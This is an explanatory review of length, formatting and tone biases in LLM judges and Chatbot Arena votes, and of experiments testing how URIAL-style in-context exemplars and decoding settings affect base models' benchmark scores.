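The URIAL team took half of their benchmark's instructions from two older benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which researchers also use on their own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's 80 questions by hand for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Every question has two turns. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge scores the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average. *CyclicJudge* (2026) still uses MT-Bench to compare models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

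AlpacaEval compares answers instead of grading them one at a time. The tested model and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the reference scores 50%.

In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But a judge can agree with people on most pairs and still favor long answers. To test for this bias, the team took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new copy in front of the old one, so that a list of five points became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 of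 the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only two. This makes length bias somewhat less of a concern for the URIAL scores, most of which came from GPT-4, though the test covers only one crude kind of padding.

AlpacaEval was much easier to influence. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added one sentence to the prompt of GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model. Asking for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information lowered the win rate to 22.9%. The model's knowledge was the same in all three cases. Restyled exemplars could have a similar effect, because a long example that the model imitates works like an instruction to write at length.

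### Taking length out of the win rate

Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the reference model's. They estimate this with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several factors:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θₘ − θᵣ) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψᵣ) · γₓ ]

Here m is the tested model, r is the reference model and x is the instruction. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns any number t into a probability, with zero becoming 50%.

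The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the length term, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judgment. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions (γₓ) and in how well models handle hard ones (ψ).

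The team first fits the regression jointly across all the models on the leaderboard to estimate each instruction's difficulty. It then fits the regression separately for each model to estimate that model's θ, φ and ψ, so adding a new model never changes the scores of older ones. To get the length-controlled win rate, the team sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for each instruction and averages the results.

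Suppose a model's quality term is −0.5, the instruction term is +0.3 and φ is 0.8 (all made-up numbers). If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The three terms add up to 0.41, which the logistic function converts to a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the chance is 45%. The judge would prefer the model's answer as written, but the regression predicts that it would prefer the reference answer if both were the same length.

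After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied much less across the same three prompts, from 41.9% to 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the reference answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in common this improvement could be chance (p = 0.07).

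The method assumes that models should be compared at equal length. It also needs both long and short answers from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. This could matter for restyling experiments, because a model that imitates short, plain examples may almost never write an answer as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. The regression would then have to extrapolate how the judge would react to one.

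Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits had a length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, depending on the requested length, so a difference of a few points between two prompts could still come from length. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% with the concise prompt and 30.3% with the detailed one, even after the correction. The gap may be leftover bias, but the concise answers may also have left out something useful.

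Developers can also exploit the length correction by cutting a model's weak answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. A penalty that keeps φ small limits this effect, but GPT-4 answers cut in this way still had a controlled win rate of 12.2%, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%.

### Style control in the chatbot arena

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. A user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The usual ranking gives each model a strength β, chosen so that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one model beats the other. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the arena, adds four style features to this calculation:

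log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The features z are the relative differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text. The team calculates each as (A − B) / (A + B) and then normalises it. A gap of 20 tokens gives a relative difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval's regression estimates a separate length effect for each model, while the arena estimates one effect per feature for all models. The strengths β from this fit determine the style-controlled ranking.

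In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), the arena's operators, by then called LMArena, added emoji and tone to the features they analyzed. A language model sorted the answers by tone, from very negative to very positive. The table shows the estimated effects from both analyses.

| Feature | 2024, length and markdown | 2024, markdown only | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
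| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 |

Length has by far the largest effect. Between two equally strong models, one unit of the normalised length feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of the list feature raises it to about 51%. If the regression leaves length out, the effect of lists more than triples. Much of the apparent appeal of lists in the arena therefore seems to come from the length of the answers that contain them.

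Style control changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the data are observational, so the regression can't rule out that longer answers are also better. Working through a reasoning problem step by step, for instance, makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

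Voters also liked a friendly tone. Before any correction for length or layout, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers did so 59% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena (the platform's current name) attributes to users who ask a model to insult them for fun.

The right correction depends on the task. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the uncorrected calculation in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two further corrections in May 2026 for battles that begin mid-conversation. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same organisation as the earlier turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes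 a rival ranking that also controls for length and markdown, along with loading time.

### Comparing the same answer in two styles

Arena votes compare answers that differ in many ways at once. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested one feature at a time. They collected answers that contained a feature, such as bold text, and made a copy of each without it. They had GPT-4 Turbo and six other preference models choose between the two versions. Most of the six are reward models, which developers use during training to score a chat model's answers and steer it towards high-scoring ones. The table shows how often each model preferred the version with the feature, over 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased model would choose that version close to 50% of the time.

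| Model | Bold | List | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 47.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 21% |

Six of the seven judges strongly preferred bold text, but they disagreed about tone. An opener such as "Absolutely" would probably help an answer judged by GPT-4 Turbo and hurt one judged by ArmoRM. Warm openers that help in an experiment with one judge may therefore not help with another.

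Zhang and colleagues also examined existing preference datasets. People and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers that were longer, used bold text and lists, and had an affirmative tone, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Winning answers were on average 20% longer than losing ones in votes from the chatbot arena, and 36% longer in GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 also tended to choose answers with emoji and links, but people did not. The slightly negative effect of emoji in the arena is consistent with this difference.

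The biases were weaker in a dataset where GPT-4 had first rated each answer on specific qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions. This is a reason to score qualities separately, as the URIAL benchmark does, although half of its scores reward style directly.

Reward models pick up such preferences from very little data. In one experiment, adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the original training data, raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51%, effectively no preference, to 77.5%. Chat models trained with biased reward models then used more bold text and lists. The URIAL team modelled its restyled answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. The exemplars' style and a GPT-4 judge's preferences may therefore come from the same kind of training, and a restyled answer may score highly partly because it resembles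 GPT-4's own writing.

More recent judges still strongly prefer markdown. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Each pair in another set of 50 contained a short answer and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded to about 2.8 times the length without adding facts. In both tests the right verdict is a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer version minus the share for the other, so zero means no bias and +1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer version.

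| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama. Length-controlled win rates don't adjust for markdown, so two answers of equal length can still get very different verdicts if only one has headings and bullets. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but a large preference remained.

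To test whether readers share this preference, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the markdown pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five automated judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o 53% of the time. The human sample is so small that even if all 60 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, and people's true rate could be from 44% to 70%. A judge at 97% is clearly outside that range, but one at 73% may be close to what readers want.

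In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested a newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Such a model receives a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. The team compared eight of them with seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026, on tests that add an irrelevant cue to one of two answers or to the instructions. They counted a judge as biased on a test if the cue made it react wrongly in clearly more than 5 of 100 cases, beyond the changes that occur when it is given the same prompt twice.

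All eight decision models were biased on at least three of the twelve tests, and some on as many as eight. They were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges, and all eight changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which the 2026 LLM judges hardly did. Emotional tone affected them most: rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. That figure combines all four tones, so we can't tell from it what a cheerful opener alone would do, but it suggests that a warm style could count against an answer with such a judge. Two of the tests pad an answer, but none compares markdown with plain text. Since these models cost about 37 times less to run than the 2026 LLM judges, researchers may well start using them to score restyled answers.

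### When the longer answer is better

Readers also find some length and structure useful, so a judge that rewards them isn't always wrong. The list that repeats its five points is a clear case of bias, because the second copy tells the reader nothing new. Soumik provides an equally clear case of justified preference, using 25 pairs that each contained a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, including Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter version when the extra words were padding. Layout can also be useful, as when numbered steps help a cook keep track of a recipe, but a two-sentence answer doesn't need a heading.

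*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* similarly splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass. A correction that removes all credit for length would therefore also remove credit for information.

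In the earlier numerical example, the length term of 0.61 raised the model's chance of winning from 45% to 60%. If half of that term came from useful details and half from padding, a fair correction would keep about 0.30, and the model would win 53% of the time. The full correction would put it at 45%, wrongly behind the reference model. The energy answer in the URIAL prompt is a realistic case, since most of its extra length is information. When a restyled prompt lengthens answers, the raw win rate includes the whole effect of the added length and the controlled rate removes it, so the real improvement probably lies between the two.

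A judge's formatting bias can be reduced without making the judge less accurate, but the method matters. Zhang and colleagues first deleted every training pair that contained bold text or a list. This removed 57% of the data, and the reward model's score on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4. They then kept all the data and trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for the effect of formatting. When they used only the quality output, the model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while its score on the difficult comparisons was 72.8.

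Human preference is also an imperfect standard for these corrections. The arena's voters favour long answers too, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that voters pay more attention to surface features than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. Restyling a prompt can therefore improve ratings from both LLM judges and human voters without making the answers more accurate, and only a test with checkable answers would reveal that.

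## What happens when parts of the prompt are removed or scrambled

Two later studies tested parts of the prompt that Lin and colleagues had mostly tested as a whole. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, from the Swiss university EPFL, removed exemplars, mixed up their questions and answers, and replaced them with exemplars from other datasets. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* ran similar tests and also tried answers written by GPT-4. Both studies found that the exemplars matter more than the rest of the prompt, and the EPFL tests suggest that the answers matter more than the questions. Neither study compared restyled answers with plain versions with the same content.

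The EPFL team printed a version of URIAL that keeps the renewable-energy question but pairs it with two different examples, an arithmetic problem about selling clips and instructions for deep-frying a turkey. All three answers contain a greeting, an agreement to help and numbered points. The turkey answer ends with a safety reminder, and none of the answers is a refusal.

### URIAL against official instruct models

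The team used MT-Bench to compare nine base models prompted with URIAL against the instruct versions released by the models' developers. Most of the URIAL scores came from AI2.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, instruct | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
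| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the developer's training in only two first-turn comparisons, both with models from the original URIAL paper. Averaged over the two turns, it scored lower for all nine models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.13 with URIAL and 8.00 after its developer's training, while GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL on the base version and 8.99 after training. The average gap was about 0.8 points on the first turn and 2.0 on the second.

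For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was widest in maths (3.25 against 6.50) and in extracting information from a text (5.95 against 8.78). It was under a point on humanities and science questions, where users mostly want a clear, friendly explanation. So the prompt seems to help most on tasks that depend heavily on presentation.

A plausible reason for URIAL's weak second turn is that every exemplar stops after one answer. To test this, the EPFL team had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each exemplar. Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B-v0.2's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68. The best results came from keeping URIAL's three exemplars and adding three two-turn ones, with a line of text between the two groups. This raised Llama to 6.71 and Mistral to 6.31, about halfway to their instruct versions' scores. Six two-turn exemplars were no better than three.

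MT-Bench relies on an LLM judge, but *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* also used tests with checkable answers, and URIAL did little to improve the base model's scores on them. On IF-Eval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit, Llama-2-7B scored 26.5% with no added prompt and 20.6% with URIAL, while its chat version scored 41.5%. At 70 billion parameters, URIAL made almost no difference (31.1% against 30.9%), and the chat version again scored much higher.

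On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, URIAL lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 30.7% to 27.5%, and the chat version scored lower still, at 18.6%. The scoring method checks only the first sentence of an answer, so a model that greets the user before giving the fact may lose the point. This drop could therefore come from the opener rather than a loss of knowledge.

### How much decoding explains

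A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks a token from those scores. With temperature T, a token with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so a top-p of 1 excludes no tokens.

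The URIAL code for MT-Bench uses greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.15. In the usual implementation, this penalty divides the score of any token that has already appeared by 1.15 if the score is positive, and multiplies it by 1.15 if it is negative. A repeated token with a score of 10 drops to about 8.7, below a new token with a score of 9. This especially helps a base model, which can get stuck repeating itself under greedy decoding. Random sampling, by contrast, occasionally picks a very improbable token, and the model then continues from that mistake.

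With URIAL's settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench without exemplars and 7.00 with URIAL. The exemplars added only about 0.4 points, and the instruct version was still a full point ahead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exemplars added 0.7 points. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, but with URIAL in the prompt almost every setting gave similar results, except a temperature of 1 with nothing excluded. The instruct version did about equally well at all settings.

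These results leave less improvement for style to explain than the original URIAL scores suggested, at least on this benchmark. They also show that the benefits of exemplars and careful decoding partly overlap, since both keep a base model from straying from the task. Exemplars will therefore look more valuable in an experiment that samples at a high temperature than in one that decodes greedily.

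Small differences between studies therefore mean little. AI2 reports an average MT-Bench score of 4.83 for Llama-2-7B with URIAL, but *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* reports 3.35. The two may have used different decoding settings. AI2's own settings also vary, and its example script for AlpacaEval uses a temperature of 0.3 and a penalty of 1.1.

### Scrambling the questions and answers

The EPFL team next changed how the exemplars' questions and answers fit together, both in URIAL's three exemplars and in a longer prompt with three more, which the team had chosen because they raised the MT-Bench score. The table gives first-turn scores.

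| Exemplars in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
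| Random answers, other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

Example questions without answers made both models perform worse than no examples did. They show the model what users ask but not how to reply, and a base model given a list of questions may well continue with more questions.

Answers without questions did almost as well as the complete exemplars. With three answers, the scores differed by 0.05 and 0.12, about as much as the judge's scores vary between runs. The model evidently doesn't need to see a question and its answer together to learn that it should answer. But this row doesn't isolate style, since the answers still contain all their facts. They also reveal much of the missing questions. For example, the opening of the turkey answer refers to "your question about deep frying a turkey".

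An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently found the same thing. They removed the questions from a four-exemplar version of URIAL and tested it with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on just-eval-instruct. The scores were close to those of the full prompt on all six aspects, including safety. So the models could refuse harmful requests after seeing an example refusal without the request it answered.

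With six exemplars, the questions mattered more. Complete exemplars beat answers alone by 0.41 points for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama, around half of the total gain over no exemplars. One possible reason is that the questions show which kind of answer suits which request. The fine-tuning experiments by An and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. When asked for common topics in computer science interviews, a model trained on questions and answers wrote a numbered list, while one trained only on the answers wrote a paragraph. The model trained only on answers also met fewer of the detailed requirements in a set of complex instructions (69% versus 77%).

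Moving each answer to the next question gives the clearest evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. The prompt keeps the same greetings, numbered lists, closings and facts, but the answers no longer match their questions. With three exemplars, this change lowered the scores by 1.95 and 1.26 points, to below the scores with no exemplars. Seeing an energy question followed by a turkey recipe presumably teaches the model that an answer need not address its question.

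The two rows with random answers are harder to interpret. In the three-exemplar prompt, scores were close to those with no exemplars when the random answers came from the same category as the question, such as an answer to a different coding question. When the answers came from another category, scores fell by a further two points or more. In the six-exemplar prompt, even answers from the same category left both models clearly below their scores with no exemplars. The EPFL team concludes that the right style is crucial, because an answer from another category has the wrong style for the question. But such an answer also has the wrong subject, so style may not be the only cause of the drop.

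Comparing the moved URIAL answers with the random answers from other categories is a better test of style. Neither set fits the questions, but the URIAL answers share one polished format. With three exemplars they scored 0.91 and 1.96 points higher, which may reflect the value of a consistent style. With six, however, Llama scored 2.13 with the moved answers and 4.36 with the random ones, which makes that explanation doubtful. Scores that vary this much probably depend on which answers happened to be paired with which questions.

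Even correct exemplars lowered the score of a model that already behaves as an assistant. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 7.92 on the first turn with an empty prompt and 7.58 with URIAL. When the prompt kept only the exemplars' questions, the model sometimes tried to answer all of them, and its score fell to 4.29.

### Exemplars from other datasets

The EPFL team found that random exemplars from a good dataset work at least as well as URIAL's carefully written ones. They used SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers generated with GPT-4 Turbo, each built around a random combination of skills. Three random SkillMix exemplars matched URIAL's three on MT-Bench's first turn for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and on average beat them for Llama-3.1-8B. Three from Evol-Instruct, an older dataset of lower quality, did worse than URIAL's.

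The SkillMix examples that the team printed differ in style from URIAL's. One answer, about a digital literacy course for older people, goes straight to the subject and has seven numbered sections. Another compares two measures of a classifier's performance and starts with a heading. Neither has a greeting, an offer of further help or a disclaimer. Two examples is a small sample, but they suggest that a prompt can work well without the friendlier parts of URIAL's style.

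The team also measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

| Exemplars | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| URIAL's three | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Three random from SkillMix | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| Ten random from SkillMix | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Thirty random from SkillMix | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Fifty random from SkillMix | 13.8% | 15.5% |

URIAL's exact figures are 8.22% and 7.28%, more than double the rates without exemplars. The exemplars therefore help even after correcting for length, and they help more than the small gain on MT-Bench suggests. Still, a base model with URIAL loses to GPT-4 Turbo more than nine times out of ten.

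Versions of GPT-4 Turbo wrote SkillMix's answers, wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. This gives SkillMix an advantage that has little to do with the quality of its content, and the length correction doesn't remove it. A model that imitates SkillMix may therefore score higher because it sounds like the judge.

First-turn MT-Bench scores rose with the number of exemplars up to about 20 or 30 and then levelled off, although Llama's prompt had room for more than 200. This would make sense if exemplars mainly show a model what an answer should look like, because 20 good examples leave little more to learn about that. Second-turn scores fell as the number of single-turn exemplars grew, to below those of the base model alone.

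Selecting exemplars worked better than simply adding more. The team tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth exemplar in the URIAL prompt, kept the one with the best MT-Bench score and then searched for a fifth and a sixth. Llama's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with the fourth exemplar and to 7.81 with all six, but the search used the same questions as the final test. On AlpacaEval, the fourth exemplar raised Llama's win rate to only 8.6% and lowered Mistral's to 7.5%.

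Both figures are well below those for three random SkillMix exemplars used without URIAL's exemplars. The team placed the added exemplars before URIAL's, so the answers closest to the new question still had URIAL's style. This could explain the difference if a model mostly imitates the nearest exemplars, but the team didn't test other orders.

With up to about 50 SkillMix examples, Mistral's first-turn scores were nearly the same whether the examples were used for fine-tuning or put in the prompt. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. But fine-tuning kept improving both models on the second turn, even though every training example had only one turn. Fine-tuned models seem to learn something general about being an assistant rather than copying the pattern of the examples, as prompted models do.

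On 25 SkillMix answers, adding URIAL to Mistral's prompt changed its next-token probabilities for the first few tokens but barely affected them afterwards. Fine-tuning on just three examples changed them throughout. Liu and colleagues, in their work on progressive in-context learning, likewise found that examples in the prompt are crucial at the start of an answer but redundant later. Once the answer is under way, the model can infer how to continue from what it has already written.

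### The comparison that is still missing

None of the tests so far removes only the greetings, lists and closings while keeping the questions and facts fixed. Prompts that show the answers without the questions keep both style and content. Moving answers to different questions breaks the match between question and answer. SkillMix exemplars differ from URIAL's in subject, length, layout and author.

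*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* reports the closest experiment, which kept URIAL's questions but replaced the answers with GPT-4's. It used Llama-2 models and a version of URIAL with the energy, torture and turkey questions. GPT-4o scored 200 answers to prompts from just-eval-instruct, half of them harmful requests.

The exemplars as a whole clearly mattered. With the preamble and headings but no exemplars, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 3.81, lower than the 4.19 the 7-billion-parameter model reached with the full prompt. Removing only the headings and other layout marks made little difference.

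The next table compares the two sets of answers, with the five aspects other than safety averaged together.

| Model | Other five aspects, URIAL answers | Other five aspects, GPT-4 answers | Safety, URIAL answers | Safety, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.04 | 3.90 | 4.97 | 3.50 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.36 | 4.39 | 4.95 | 3.84 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.79 | 4.79 | 5.00 | 4.92 |

Outside safety, the hand-restyled answers had almost no advantage over GPT-4's for the two larger models. GPT-4 already writes in much the same style (its energy answer starts with "Certainly!", lists six numbered sources and ends with a summary), so the result doesn't show that style is unimportant. It does suggest that the exact wording of URIAL's answers matters little, and that an ordinary chat model can write equally good exemplars for most purposes.

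Part of the safety gap comes from a single sentence. URIAL's and GPT-4's answers to a question about how to torture a friend both express sympathy and suggest better options, but only URIAL's includes "However, I cannot assist with that request." When the researchers inserted this sentence into GPT-4's answer, safety rose from 3.50 to 3.88 for the smallest model and from 3.84 to 4.36 for the middle one, closing about a quarter of the gap for the first and nearly half for the second. This is a rare test of a single change to an exemplar, although it adds a decision to refuse and not just a style.

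### Newer base models

No published study appears to have repeated these tests on base models released in 2025 or 2026, whose unaided answers can differ greatly in quality from those of older models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, used a reward model to score two small base models' unaided answers to AlpacaEval instructions. Qwen3-1.7B, from 2025, averaged 1.81, and Llama-3.2-1B, from 2024, averaged −17.96, where higher is better. This leaves exemplars much less to improve in Qwen3-1.7B's answers. The model's output can still depend on the prompt's format, though, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that its base version produces gibberish when given a prompt in chat format.

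How much decoding matters also varies by model. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), lowering the temperature raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from about 50% to 70%, but raised Qwen3-8B-Base's by only about one percentage point.

Exemplars can also leave much of a newer model's ability unused. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave base models four worked maths problems and then started each new answer with a few fixed tokens. Starting with "Okay," on a new line raised Olmo-3-32B's accuracy from 44.4% to 87.0%, and "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's from 52.3% to 83.0%. Similar openings made almost no difference to post-trained Olmo models. The problems have definite answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gains.

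## Testing one style at a time: structure, length and tone

RIDE (Restyled In-context-learning Demonstration Exemplars), by Hua and colleagues, comes closest to the missing comparison. They had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary exemplars in several styles and measured how each version changed a base model's answers. Of the individual styles, a human-like tone helped most, but combining all the styles helped far more. However, GPT-4o also judged the answers, and its rewrites often added information as well as changing the style.

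### Value impact

The team's measure, value impact, is the average change in the judge's score when one exemplar goes into the prompt. Let q be a query, o the base model's answer to q without an exemplar, and o_c its answer with exemplar c. For an aspect v, such as helpfulness,

value impact of c on v = (1 / |Q|) · Σ [ v(o_c) − v(o) ]

where the sum runs over all queries in the set Q, and |Q| is the number of queries.

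As an example with made-up scores, suppose the query is "Why is the sky blue?" Without an exemplar, the base model repeats the question and rambles, and the judge gives it 2 for helpfulness and 3 for engagement. With an exemplar about making coffee in the prompt, the model explains the scattering of light in four dry numbered points and gets 4 for helpfulness and 2 for engagement, a change of +2 and −1. Hua and colleagues averaged such changes over 50 questions from just-eval-instruct, using its six aspects.

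They first tested ordinary exemplars, most of them from UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and looked for the style that might explain each high score. The French press answer scored highest on helpfulness (0.52) and clarity (0.85), which they attributed to its numbered steps. A list of bands that opens with "Sure" and ends with "I hope you find something you like!" scored highest on engagement, which they attributed to its human-like tone.

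Comparing single answers is an unreliable way to identify the effect of a style, because the answers also differ in subject. A letter asking a landlord to repair a window had the highest value impact on depth, supposedly because it was long, but its impact was only 0.01 higher than that of the French press answer, and it lowered clarity by 0.67. Rewriting the same answers in different styles is a much better test.

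### The same exemplars in five versions

For this test, the team took the 20 UltraChat exemplars with the highest value impact. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in four ways:

- **Three-part:** an introductory sentence, a list and a summary.
- **Lengthy:** more detail with the same meaning.
- **Human-like:** a conversational or first-person tone.
- **Combined:** all three at once.

The fifth version was the original. Exemplars that refuse harmful requests had a separate refusal style. The table shows the average value impact of the 20 exemplars in each version.

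| Aspect | Original | Three-part | Lengthy | Human-like | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Factuality | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Depth | 0.19 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.57 | 0.74 |
| Engagement | −0.56 | −1.63 | −1.47 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

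The three-part structure made answers clearer and more helpful, but also shallower and much less engaging, so its average was no better than the original's. Of the styles tested separately, extra length improved helpfulness the most and was the only one to improve depth, but it reduced engagement almost as much as the three-part structure did. Only the human-like tone made answers more engaging than they were without an exemplar, which mostly explains its higher average.

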